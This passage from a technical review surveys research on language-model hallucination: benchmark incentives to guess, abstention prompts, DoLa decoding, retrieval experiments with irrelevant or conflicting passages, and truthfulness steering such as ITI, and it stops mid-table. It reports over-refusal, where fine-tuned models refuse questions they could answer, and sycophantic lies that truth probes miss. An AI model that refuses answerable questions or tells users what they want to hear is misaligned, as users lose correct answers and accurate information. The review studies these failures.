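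The mathematics of guessing is hard to dispute, and Kalai and colleagues call the proof trivial. The causal claim is less secure because it assumes that developers select and train models by these scores. That is plausible, but the filter experiment does not measure it. OpenAI's summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, concedes that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Other pressures may also encourage guessing. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that the people who rate answers during training often prefer a confident, fluent reply to a hedged one. If so, changing the benchmarks would leave part of the incentive to guess in place.

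*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds that four older benchmarks (MMLU, HellaSwag, HumanEval and GSM8K) don't reward abstention either. The incentive to guess also varies with the format of the test. On a question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. When the model has to write a program or work out a number, a blind guess earns almost nothing, so the model gains little from guessing unless it has some relevant knowledge.

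### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating a benchmark's penalty only helps if the model acts on it. Moon tested this on short factual questions with 12 versions of small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters). Moon prompted each model to abstain if its chance of being correct was below a threshold, and told it that abstaining would earn credit equal to that threshold. With a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added one line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%.

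The models' responses to a changed threshold suggest that they were not following the rule. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but with the extra line in place it lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, and without the line it lowered it by 5.5 points. Some models answered questions at a high threshold that they had declined at a lower one, which is inconsistent if their estimate of their own knowledge stays the same. These inconsistent decisions affected up to 40% of the questions.

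Moon tested whether the models failed to follow the rule because they could not estimate their chances of being correct. On 50 questions, the prompt included a candidate answer, the probability that it was correct and the rule again, so the model only had to compare the probability with the threshold. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

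Larger models respond more to the threshold. Moon reports that the four frontier models in the *Nature* study abstained more as it rose, although at 75% and 90% all of them still scored below a system that always abstains. In an earlier study that Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained too often, declining to answer 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Moon also reports that *I-CALM* (2026), which tries to encourage abstention without retraining the model, found that a reward for abstaining affected how often models answered far more than a penalty for errors did.

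Another option is to withhold any answer whose recalibrated P(True) falls below the threshold, rather than letting the model decide whether to abstain. When recalibrated with labels from the same test questions, this method did better than the "I abstain" prompt at a threshold of 50%. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse than the prompt at a threshold of 75%.

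A change in the prompt's wording can therefore be enough to make a model abstain more often. To credit a model with better judgement, evaluators have to show which questions it declined and whether its choices change when the stakes change.

### How a joint score can hide more falsehoods

The same difficulty affects methods said to make models more truthful. DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", changes how a model picks its next token. It compares the predictions from an earlier layer and the last one, and favours tokens whose probability has grown between the two. Asked for the capital of Washington State, a model may give "Seattle" a fairly high probability at every layer, while "Olympia" gains probability only in the later ones, so DoLa would favour "Olympia".

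Chuang and colleagues tested it on TruthfulQA's open questions with four sizes of LLaMA, a family of models from Meta. They compared it with ordinary decoding and with contrastive decoding, which subtracts the predictions of a smaller model. These are the percentages for LLaMA-33B:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Both | "I have no comment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 62.5 | 69.0 | 31.7 | 38.1 |
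| DoLa | 56.4 | 92.4 | 49.1 | 8.2 |
| Contrastive decoding | 81.5 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 62.7 |

DoLa raised the joint score by 17.4 points, to the highest of the three. But truthfulness fell by 6.1 points, so the share of untruthful replies grew from 37.5% to 43.6%. DoLa raised truthfulness at the other three model sizes but not at this one, although Chuang and colleagues write that it consistently raises it. The biggest change was that the model declined to answer less often. When asked about the effects of red shoes, it had replied "I have no comment", which the grader marked truthful. With DoLa, it replied that they make it harder to hide, which the grader marked false.

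Whether DoLa improved LLaMA-33B depends on the penalty for a false reply. If a reply scores one point for being both truthful and informative, zero for being truthful but uninformative, and minus one for being false, ordinary decoding scores −5.8 per 100 questions, DoLa 5.5 and contrastive decoding 18.2. DoLa would beat ordinary decoding until the penalty reached about 2.9 points. But it loses to contrastive decoding once the penalty exceeds half a point, although DoLa's joint score is 12 points higher.

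Even the multiple-choice scores can move in opposite directions. DoLa raised LLaMA-33B's MC2 from 49.5 to 62.3 but lowered its MC1 from 31.7 to 30.5, so a study that reported only one score could accurately claim either a large gain or a small loss.

### How reliable the graders are

Most of these numbers depend on a language model that marks the answers, so they include its mistakes. For short factual answers the error seems small. Moon labelled 240 randomly chosen replies without knowing which model had written them or how the graders had marked them, and a separate copy of Claude served as a second rater. The main grader, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, agreed with the final labels on 97.1% of replies, and a second language model agreed on 95.4%. A program that searched for matching names and refusal phrases agreed on only 83.8%.

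The choice of grader can change a conclusion. When Moon graded answers with the matching program instead of the language model, two of the study's tests gave a different result. Both tests checked whether the models' decisions to answer were in line with their own confidence.

Older graders may also make mistakes. TruthfulQA's grader should mark "I have no comment" as uninformative. In the DoLa experiment, LLaMA-33B gave that reply to 38.1% of the questions under ordinary decoding, but the grader marked only 31.0% of its replies as uninformative. Either some of the "no comment" replies went on to say more, or the grader wrongly marked some of them as informative.

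Longer answers are harder to grade. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* reports that language-model judges favour length even when the longer answer contains errors, and that they often pass fluent hallucinations as correct. These mistakes are worse than random noise because they help the system that guesses more. If a judge accepted one wrong answer in ten in the 100-question example, system A would get credit for three wrong answers and system B for fewer than one, and B's lead on the three-way score would shrink from 9 points to under 5. If the judge accepted one in five, the lead would almost disappear.

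## Experiments that vary the retrieved documents

Researchers who run a model themselves can choose which documents go in its prompt. They ask the same question with no documents, with irrelevant documents, and with a passage that contains the answer, then compare the replies. If the model answers correctly with no documents but fails when irrelevant ones are added, the added documents caused the failure.

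### Irrelevant and supporting passages

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, ran this experiment on two small open models. They tested each model in the language in which it knew more, English for LLaMA-3.1-8B and Chinese for Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions were short and factual, and a single passage was enough to answer each one. They chose irrelevant passages that resembled the question. For a question about when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended, one such passage described a bobsleigh event that debuted at those Games.

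The researchers sampled 16 answers to each question and took the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence in words, using four prompts. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for the English version of RGB, a test set for retrieval systems.

| Passages in the prompt | Sample agreement | Stated confidence (simplest prompt) |
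|---|---|---|
| None | 0.127 | 0.445 |
| 10 irrelevant | 0.192 | 0.139 |
| 1 supporting, 9 irrelevant | 0.026 | 0.208 |
| 5 supporting, 5 irrelevant | 0.010 | 0.023 |
| 1 supporting, 19 irrelevant | 0.028 | 0.042 |

When the researchers measured the model's confidence by sample agreement, irrelevant passages made it less reliable and one supporting passage made it much more reliable. With the simplest prompt, the score for stated confidence instead improved when they added ten irrelevant passages and worsened when they replaced one of those with a supporting passage. The answers were mostly right with the supporting passage, so the model's stated confidence was probably too low. A developer who relied on stated confidence could conclude that irrelevant passages make the model's confidence more reliable.

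The Chinese results were less consistent. Ten irrelevant passages barely changed the score for sample agreement (0.250 to 0.261). One supporting passage among ten lowered the score to 0.078, but with five it was higher, at 0.150.

Part of the improvement comes from accuracy rather than self-knowledge, because a model that is nearly always right gets a good Brier score simply by being sure of everything. With one supporting passage, 86% of Qwen's answers were right, so a constant confidence of 86% would have scored roughly 0.12. Sample agreement got a better score, 0.078, so it did help separate right answers from wrong ones. With ten irrelevant passages, only 17% of the answers Qwen gave were right. A constant confidence of 17% would have scored about 0.14, much better than the 0.261 for sample agreement, because Qwen's samples agreed far more often than its accuracy justified.

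### Overconfidence and over-refusal together

These scores leave out refusals, which Zhou and colleagues analysed separately. Before adding documents, they sorted the questions by how reliably the model answered them from memory. They treated the two groups it answered most reliably as questions it should answer, so refusing one of these counts as over-refusal.

Without documents, Qwen refused none of the known questions and answered 22% of them wrongly. With ten irrelevant passages, it refused 36% and answered 50% wrongly. Its refusal rate across all questions, known and unknown, was also 36%, so its refusals were almost unrelated to whether it knew the answer.

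A model can be overconfident and still refuse too much because the two measurements cover different questions. Agreement measures confidence only on questions the model answers. Suppose a model can recall that Osei heads the institute, and the retriever returns ten pages about the institute's budget and buildings. If one page quotes a finance director, the model might give that person's name in all 16 samples, which counts as full confidence in a wrong answer. If no page contains a plausible name, the model might reply that the documents don't contain the answer. The first reply adds to overconfidence and the second to over-refusal, although the model could have answered correctly both times without the pages.

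Making the model uniformly more cautious or bolder would therefore ease one problem and worsen the other. The model has to detect that the passages are irrelevant and answer from what it learned in training.

Giving a model ten irrelevant passages is a severe test. Dai and colleagues cite a study in which 34% of the top ten Google results for Natural Questions were irrelevant to the answer, as were 50% for PopQA, another question set. Most searches in that study therefore probably returned something useful. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, a single useful passage was enough to stop Qwen refusing altogether.

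### Training the models to refuse

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether fine-tuning could correct these refusals. R-tuning trains the model to answer "I don't know" to questions it gets wrong without documents. In-context fine-tuning adds passages to the training prompts. In one version, all the passages were irrelevant, and the target was the correct answer if the model knew it and a refusal if it did not. A second version used only supporting passages and a third mixed the two kinds. In both, the target was always the correct answer.

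The table shows the results for Qwen. Overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper refusals.

| Version of Qwen | Accuracy, 10 irrelevant | Over-refusal, 10 irrelevant | Brier, 10 irrelevant | Accuracy, 1 of 10 supporting | Brier, 1 of 10 supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 29.0% | 35.5% | 0.325 | 86.3% | 0.079 |
| R-tuning | 45.7% | 67.8% | 0.408 | 83.0% | 0.127 |
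| In-context, irrelevant passages | 62.0% | 27.0% | 0.216 | 78.7% | 0.164 |
| In-context, supporting passages | 40.0% | 0% | 0.204 | 82.7% | 0.068 |
| In-context, both kinds | 43.0% | 0% | 0.189 | 82.0% | 0.085 |

R-tuning nearly doubled over-refusal when all ten passages were irrelevant. Overall accuracy still rose, because the model also refused many questions it would have answered wrongly. In-context fine-tuning reduced over-refusal, but the two versions with a rate of zero had no refusals in their training examples and never refused any question. When given only irrelevant passages, they got about 60% of the questions wrong.

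The version trained on irrelevant passages had the best overall accuracy in that condition, but it did worst when a supporting passage was present, refusing 23% of the questions while the original model refused none. It had learned to refuse when its memory held no answer, and sometimes did so even when the passage contained the answer.

Neither kind of training reliably improved calibration. R-tuning improved the Brier score (lower is better) from 0.245 to 0.191 without documents, but worsened it in both conditions in the table. Training on irrelevant passages improved the score when the test passages were irrelevant, but doubled it when one was supporting. With ten irrelevant passages, a version that never refused was the best calibrated. A model that refuses well therefore can't be assumed to be well calibrated, or vice versa.

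Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a similarly disappointing result with Mistral 7B in *Sufficient Context*. They fine-tuned it on 2,000 questions with retrieved passages, and changed the target answer to "I don't know" for 400 of them whose passages didn't contain enough information. On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, training reduced abstentions from 11.8% to 2.2% and raised wrong answers from 59.4% to 74.8%. But results varied greatly between saved versions of the model, and the researchers kept the version with the most correct answers. That choice favours a model that guesses, so the result is weak evidence against training with refusals in general.

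### Checking memory before refusing

Zhou and colleagues also built a rule for when to abstain, based on the model's uncertainty with and without documents. If uncertainty is low enough without them, the system can rely on memory. The change in uncertainty when the documents are added helps show whether they contribute anything. The rule applies a cut-off for abstaining only when neither memory nor the documents seem to hold the answer. They chose all the cut-offs on a separate set of questions.

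They compared this with a simpler rule that withholds any answer whose uncertainty exceeds a single cut-off. With ten irrelevant passages and the untrained model, the simple rule over-refused 77% of known questions and the two-stage rule 28%. The two-stage rule also raised overall accuracy from 44% to 52%. Combining it with the model trained on irrelevant passages gave the best result, with 73% overall accuracy and 18% over-refusal.

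The combination worked better than training alone, but this test favours memory, because falling back on it can't lose a correct answer from the documents when every passage is irrelevant. If the model confidently answers "Keller" from memory but the retriever finds a current page naming Osei, a rule that trusts confident memory could discard the right page. The rule also needs samples both with and without documents, so each answer takes more compute.

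### Passages that fall short of an answer

A passage can be on the right topic and still not answer the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that explains what a 404 error means is relevant but doesn't identify the laboratory as CERN.

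Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. The answer doesn't have to be true, so a system can judge sufficiency before it knows the correct answer. For example, an old page naming Keller would be sufficient for the question of who heads the institute.

The researchers labelled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, then asked language models to do the same. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time. Labels based only on whether the known answer appeared in the text matched 81% of the time, and this method requires an answer key.

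They then tested five models on the hand-labelled questions:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient context | Wrong, insufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 19.2% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

All five models abstained on at least half of the questions with insufficient context, but gave wrong answers to 15% to 40% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the fewest errors with sufficient context and the second most without it, so a model's accuracy with sufficient context is a poor guide to how it behaves when context is lacking. Only about 52 questions had insufficient context, so one question changes a score by almost two percentage points, and the smaller differences between models mean little.

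On three larger benchmarks, where Gemini judged whether the context was sufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. They also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. For others, the passage supplied one fact and the model recalled the rest. A system that refused whenever the context was insufficient would therefore withhold many correct answers.

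Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label together with the model's own estimate of its chance of being right to predict which answers were wrong. At most levels of coverage (the share of questions answered), this made the answers given more accurate than using that estimate alone. The gain exceeded 10 percentage points for Gemma in some settings on HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. On MuSiQue, the label added nothing for Gemma, which got most of the questions wrong whether or not the context was sufficient.

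Retrieval also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% without documents to 52% with them, and GPT-4o's fell from 34% to 31%. Some of this is desirable, since documents let a model answer questions it couldn't answer before. But models may also answer when the documents don't help. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10% of questions without documents and 66% with insufficient context.

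Differences in the models' initial refusal rates and in the passages may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages increased refusals. Without documents, Qwen refused only 3% of questions, so its rate had little room to fall, while Claude refused 84%. The passages differed because an insufficient passage may contain part of the answer. Neither study shows that retrieval generally makes models more or less willing to abstain.

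### Passages that contradict memory or each other

False passages pose a different problem because they offer an answer. *Task Matters* (2025) tested models on passages that contradicted their parametric knowledge and varied which source the task required. Whether a model had to use the passage or its memory, the other source interfered, so telling it which one to use was not enough to make it ignore the other. Conflict lowered performance on every kind of task except those that needed no knowledge.

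When the task required answering from memory, plausible passages did more harm than implausible ones. This harm can be large even in recent models. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on such tasks fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the passage plausibly contradicted what the model had learned in training.

In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied passages that contradict one another. Their dataset has 5,781 examples, and they tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The best accuracy was 68% when the passages came from different dates, 62% when one contained misinformation, and 44% when the model had to find a flaw in a chain of reasoning.

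Faithfulness is the share of a model's claims that the passages support, so a claim repeated from a false passage counts as faithful. On the misinformation questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher faithfulness score than GPT-5 (90% vs. 83%) but answered fewer questions correctly (39% vs. 62%).

The order of the passages may also matter. Yang and colleagues estimated each passage's contribution to a summary by measuring how the summary's likelihood changed as they added or removed passages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first passage accounted for 69% of the total contribution when the passages described different people or things with the same name, although a careful summary would have covered each of them.

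### Invented and natural conflicts

To create a conflict, researchers often take a true passage and replace the key name with another of the same type. Dai and colleagues built their misleading passages this way, in one case changing the iPhone 16's processor from the A18 to the A17. This gives the researcher control over the error, but the rest of the passage still describes the original fact. Unlike a genuine old page about Keller, a page about Osei's career with Keller's name pasted in would contain details that don't fit Keller, and a model might reject it for that reason.

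How the false passage is constructed can change the result. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* compares two experiments. In the first, from 2021, models answered from memory 47% of the time after a name in the passage was swapped. In the second, from 2024, models followed the passage 96% of the time when it was fluent text written to support the false answer. The paper attributes the gap to the quality of the evidence.

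Natural conflicts also have more varied causes. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) lists outdated information, disputed opinions and ambiguous questions alongside factual contradictions. The right reply depends on the cause. If one page is outdated, the model should use the newer one, but if sources give different opinions, it should report both.

Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, compared datasets of invented conflicts with pages from real searches. They collected 1,329 claims from fact-checking sites, searched for evidence with Google and Bing, and had people label whether each passage supported or refuted the claim. Half of the passages took no clear position or contained too little information to settle the claim, while the datasets of invented conflicts had no such passages.

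They then measured how the evidence shifted the probabilities that two small models assigned to "True", "False" and "None". In the artificial datasets, passages that refuted a claim often shifted the probabilities away from the answer the evidence supported. This rarely happened with real passages, although real supporting passages also had less influence than artificial ones. Studies that use artificial conflicts may therefore exaggerate both how strongly models resist evidence and how easily a passage can change their answers.

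Hagström and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's unaided verdict conflicted with 97% of the supporting passages in one artificial dataset and 58% of those in the real one. The lower figure still does not fit well with their description of conflicts with memory as rare in retrieved text. The rate for ordinary searches could be quite different, because fact-checkers pick disputed claims.

### Cause and scope

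The clearest causal evidence comes from replacing one of ten irrelevant passages with a supporting one. Accuracy improved sharply, and the new passage must be the cause because the question, the model and the number of passages stayed the same. Adding ten more irrelevant passages barely changed the Brier score for sample agreement (0.026 to 0.028), which suggests that the presence of an answer mattered more than the length of the prompt. The calibration comparisons are slightly less certain because they exclude refusals, and the model answered a different set of questions with each set of passages.

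Joren and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence of cause because they sorted existing examples by sufficiency instead of changing the documents for each question. Questions for which a search engine fails to find sufficient documents may also be harder for the model, so Gemma's rise from 10% to 66% wrong could reflect harder questions as well as the effect of the passages. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) avoids this problem by changing the context in controlled steps, including a version with a fluent but false name. As its title indicates, instructing small models to abstain did not protect them from misleading passages.

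Even a well-controlled swap doesn't reveal what happens inside the model. A wrong answer after ten irrelevant passages could mean that the model failed to recall the right name, or that it recalled the name but gave more weight to the passages. These two failures would look the same in the output but might need different remedies.

The experiments on calibration used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger models may be better at recognising distractors. Joren and colleagues found wrong answers in the leading models of 2024, but those models are now two years old. Yang and colleagues tested newer models and measured accuracy, faithfulness and the balance between sources, but did not measure abstention.

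Short factual questions also make the choice simpler than it often is. The model either gives a name or declines, and researchers can easily check whether 16 names match. Sixteen versions of a legal memo would differ in wording even if they agreed on the law, and only some of their claims might have support. The best reply would then keep the supported claims and note where support is missing. In practice, a system could also search again if its first results were irrelevant, but the model in these experiments had to work with the passages it was given.

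## Steering models toward true answers

Steering assumes that a model's activations can carry information about whether a statement is true even when the model writes something false. It can't supply a fact that the model lacks.

Some of the evidence comes from behaviour alone. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), which introduced ITI, cites earlier findings that a model can get a question wrong in one prompt and right in another, and that it can often judge its own answers accurately. For instance, a model might write "Keller" when asked who heads the institute, but reject "Keller" when asked whether that answer is correct.

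### What truth probes detect

Li and colleagues looked for more direct evidence inside LLaMA-7B. The model has 32 layers with 32 attention heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. Each head gathers information from earlier tokens and adds it to the current token's vector. The researchers paired TruthfulQA's 817 questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs. They ran each pair through the model and recorded every head's output at the last token of the answer.

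They then trained one probe per head on four-fifths of the pairs and tested the probes on the rest. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the head's output and converts it into a probability that the answer is true. Many of the probes did no better than chance (50%). The best, for a head in layer 14, had an accuracy of 83.3%. A single probe trained on the outputs of all the heads reached only 84.4%.

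Li and colleagues report a difference of 40% between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers, which they describe as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". The comparison favours the probe, because it learned from labelled examples and only had to classify an answer that someone else had written, while the model had to produce one.

A more basic objection is that true and false answers can also differ in wording, topic or familiarity, and a probe will use any difference that separates them. TruthfulQA's false answers are mostly popular misconceptions, so a probe trained on them could learn to detect features typical of myths rather than falsehood in general.

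Negation is a simple test of this. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the same kind of statement with "not" added. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated true affirmative statements from false ones almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10 they got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating the false ones as true. A probe would do this if it detected only that two names belong together, because it would then rate "Osei heads the institute" and "Osei does not head the institute" as equally true. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both forms.

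Results are mixed on whether probes transfer between tasks. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes for Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though less well with "or". *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) used a version of the same model and two others, and found that probes trained on one task often failed on another. Two probes did better on each other's tasks when their directions matched more closely.

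*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may explain part of the disagreement. In the larger Llama-3.3-70B, probes transferred well among five types of truth but missed sycophantic lies, in which the model says what the user seems to want. A probe trained on all the types together did well on each, so a general truth direction can exist even when narrower training fails to find it. Ordinary truth probes detected sycophantic lies better in base models than in chat models, which suggests that chat training makes the model represent sycophantic lying less like other kinds of falsehood. If a chatbot repeats "Keller" to please the user, a probe trained on plain facts may therefore miss the lie.

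An accurate probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. Huang recommends comparing the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction, since any disturbance might alter what a model writes.

### How ITI moves the activations

Most steering methods add a vector to an activation:

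h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The methods differ mainly in how they find v, where they add it and how they choose α.

ITI starts with the probes. It ranks the heads by probe accuracy and keeps the best K, which was 48 in the main experiments. For each of these heads, it averages the outputs for truthful answers, averages the outputs for untruthful ones and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, scaled to length 1, is the direction θ. The probes therefore choose the heads, but the vector comes from the averages. ITI also measures σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ. Then, each time the model generates a token, ITI changes the output x of each chosen head to

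x′ = x + ασθ

The other heads stay as they were.

Suppose a head's output had only two numbers, with an average of (4, 5) for truthful answers and (1, 1) for untruthful ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so θ is (0.6, 0.8). To find how far any output lies along θ, we multiply its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then add the results. That puts the truthful average at 6.4, the untruthful average at 1.4 and the midpoint at 3.9.

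Suppose σ is 3 and the model, partway through an answer, produces the output (2, 1), which lies at 2.0. With α = 1, ITI adds 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.8, 2.4). The new output is (3.8, 3.4), which lies at 5.0, on the truthful side of the midpoint.

Li and colleagues used much larger values of α, usually 15 or 20. At 15, the output in this example would land at (29, 37), or 47 along θ, far beyond the average truthful answer. ITI therefore pushes 48 heads well outside their usual range, in the same direction for every question, even when a head's output is already on the truthful side. It relies on the rest of the model to handle the shifted outputs.

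The push adds the same vector to a layer every time. Li and colleagues point out that a developer can therefore store the vector in the layer's bias terms, which are constants that the model adds to its activations. The edited model then runs with almost no extra computation. This technically changes the stored weights, but without further training.

### What ITI gained on TruthfulQA

In their main comparison, Li and colleagues tested ITI against supervised fine-tuning and few-shot prompting, giving each method the same number of questions, about 41, or 5% of the total. Supervised fine-tuning trained all of the model's weights to favour true answers over false ones, alternating with training on ordinary web text to preserve the model's general ability. Few-shot prompting put example questions and answers in the prompt. Li and colleagues calculated the joint score by multiplying the percentage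 of truthful replies by the percentage of informative ones, whereas the DoLa study counted replies that were both.

| LLaMA-7B | Joint score | Truthful | MC1 | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.5 | 31.6 | 25.7 | 2.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 24.2 | 2.10 |
| ITI | 43.5 | 49.1 | 25.9 | 2.48 |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5 | 49.5 | 32.5 | not given |
| Few-shot prompting with ITI | 51.4 | 53.5 | 32.5 | not given |

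ITI beat fine-tuning by 7.4 points on the joint score but by only 2 on truthfulness. Most of its lead came from informativeness, which works out to about 89% for ITI and 77% for the fine-tuned model. Forty-one questions are very few for fine-tuning a whole model, so the result is weak evidence of how fine-tuning would perform with a large enough training set.

Few-shot prompting beat both, and it needs no access to the model's weights or activations. Adding ITI to the prompting raised the joint score by 1.9 points.

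The last column measures the damage to ordinary text prediction. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better. In a separate experiment, the researchers found the directions on one half of TruthfulQA, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. ITI raised LLaMA-7B's joint score from 30.5 to 42.3, but it also raised cross-entropy on web text from 2.16 to 2.41. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability of the actual next token fell from about 11.5% to 9%.

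In the same experiment, a random direction used as a control scored 31.2 at the same α of 20, barely above the unchanged model. Using the probe's weights as the direction gave 34.8 at the best strength. The difference between the averages therefore works better than either a random direction or the probe's weights. This is good evidence that the direction affects truthfulness on TruthfulQA, although it could still be a direction for avoiding myths.

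ITI raised scores more on two chatbots built from LLaMA-7B, but it also worsened their next-token prediction more. Alpaca's joint score doubled from 32.5 to 65.1, while its cross-entropy rose from 2.56 to 2.92. Vicuna's joint score rose from 51.5 to 74.0, but its cross-entropy rose from 2.63 to 3.36, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct next token.

Li and colleagues also applied the directions, unchanged, to other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. Both tests compared the probability the model assigned to the true answer with the probability it assigned to a plausible false one written by GPT-4. The model did not generate answers and was given no documents, so these gains may not carry over to the answers a user would read.

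### ITI on newer models

Results on later models are inconsistent. In *REAL*, Zhan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ITI on several of them while developing a different way to choose heads. ITI raised MC1 from 28.5 to 32.8 on Llama-2-7B-chat, but lowered it from 38.6 to 36.7 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 40.2 to 24.5 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. When Qwen wrote its own answers, ITI reduced the share that a GPT-5-mini judge marked truthful from 76% to 57%. Asked to name the villainous gremlin, the unsteered model replied "I have no comment". With ITI, it named "Harry Futterman" instead of Stripe, the correct answer.

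Zhan and colleagues suspect that ITI fails on these models because their attention heads share some components. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct has the same design, and Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Query-Routed Activation Editing with Truth-hierarchical Preference Optimization* that ITI raised its MC1 from 39.1 to 41.1.

The choice of heads seems to matter. Zhan and colleagues ranked the heads with small neural networks, which can detect more complicated patterns than the simple probes, and steered the more relevant heads more strongly. Steering along the same kind of mean difference then raised Qwen's MC1 to 44.4, about 4 points above the unsteered model. Much of ITI's failure on Qwen therefore came from steering the wrong heads or weighting them badly.

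Even on a single model, the benefit of ITI depends on how the test is set up. Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, also ran ITI on Llama-2-7B-chat, and MC1 fell from 37.6 to 37.0. Their unsteered model scored 9 points higher than the one in *REAL*, so the two teams must have set up the test differently, and that difference changed the score more than ITI did.

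### Why one strength does not suit every question

ITI applies the same push whether or not the model was about to answer correctly. In the two-number example, an output at 2.0 needs a push of 1.9 to reach the midpoint, while an output at 6.0 needs none. A weak push may not correct the first answer, and a strong one may make the second worse.

As a result, the average score over a whole test rises and then falls as steering gets stronger. Zhan and colleagues found that ITI with 48 steered heads gave Llama-2-7B-chat its best MC1, 35.2, at a strength of 10. At a strength of 20, MC1 was 26.1, below the unsteered model's 28.5. Steering too many heads also lowered MC1, to 17.8 when all 1,024 were steered. Li and colleagues found that when the model writes its own replies, stronger steering also makes it answer "I have no comment" more often.

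Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression* that different questions needed different steering strengths to get a correct answer. For some, such as "What flag is red and has a gold star?", no strength they tried worked. Their method, LITO, therefore tries several strengths and can decline to answer.

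LITO runs the model five times on each question, with α set to 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. For each answer it keeps the text, the average of the last layer's activations and a confidence score, which is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A small recurrent network processes the five sets of activations in order, so it can use how the answer changes as α increases, and predicts whether each answer is correct. LITO then returns the answer with the highest confidence score among those predicted to be correct, or "I have no comment" if there are none. Training the network requires labelled examples, 3,000 for each of the three sets of short questions.

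To score the result, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it is either correct or a refusal, and compute

TA = √(truthfulness × accuracy)

On Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B-chat scored 29.2 without steering, 31.7 with ITI at its best single strength and 38.8 with LITO. On TruthfulQA, LITO scored 49.6 and ITI 49.9. A simpler rule scored 33.5 on Natural Questions. It took the most confident of the five answers and withheld it if its confidence was 0.6 or lower.

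The TA score can rise without any more correct answers. A model that gets 30 of 100 questions right and the rest wrong has a TA of 30. If it instead declines to answer half of the questions it got wrong, its TA rises to 44. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO gives up some accuracy for truthfulness. Much of its benefit therefore comes from withholding answers that are likely to be wrong. LITO also takes five times as long as ITI.

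Liao and colleagues adapt more than the strength. Their method, QRAE, chooses different heads for each question and adjusts the direction as well. During training, it scores each head by how far apart the outputs for true and false answers to a question lie, compared with how much they vary within each group:

score = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (s₊ + s₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the means of the outputs for the true and false answers, and s₊ and s₋ are the variances of those outputs. A new question has no labelled answers, so a small network learns to predict the scores from the question's activations. QRAE steers the 48 heads with the highest predicted scores, applying stronger steering to those that score higher.

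A second network turns the usual mean-difference vector into one fitted to the question. Its training rewards vectors that make true answers more likely than false ones, and the best answer more likely than other true ones. Liao and colleagues compared the whole system with earlier methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, again finding the directions on one half of TruthfulQA and testing on the other:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Truthful | Informative | Joint score | MC1 |
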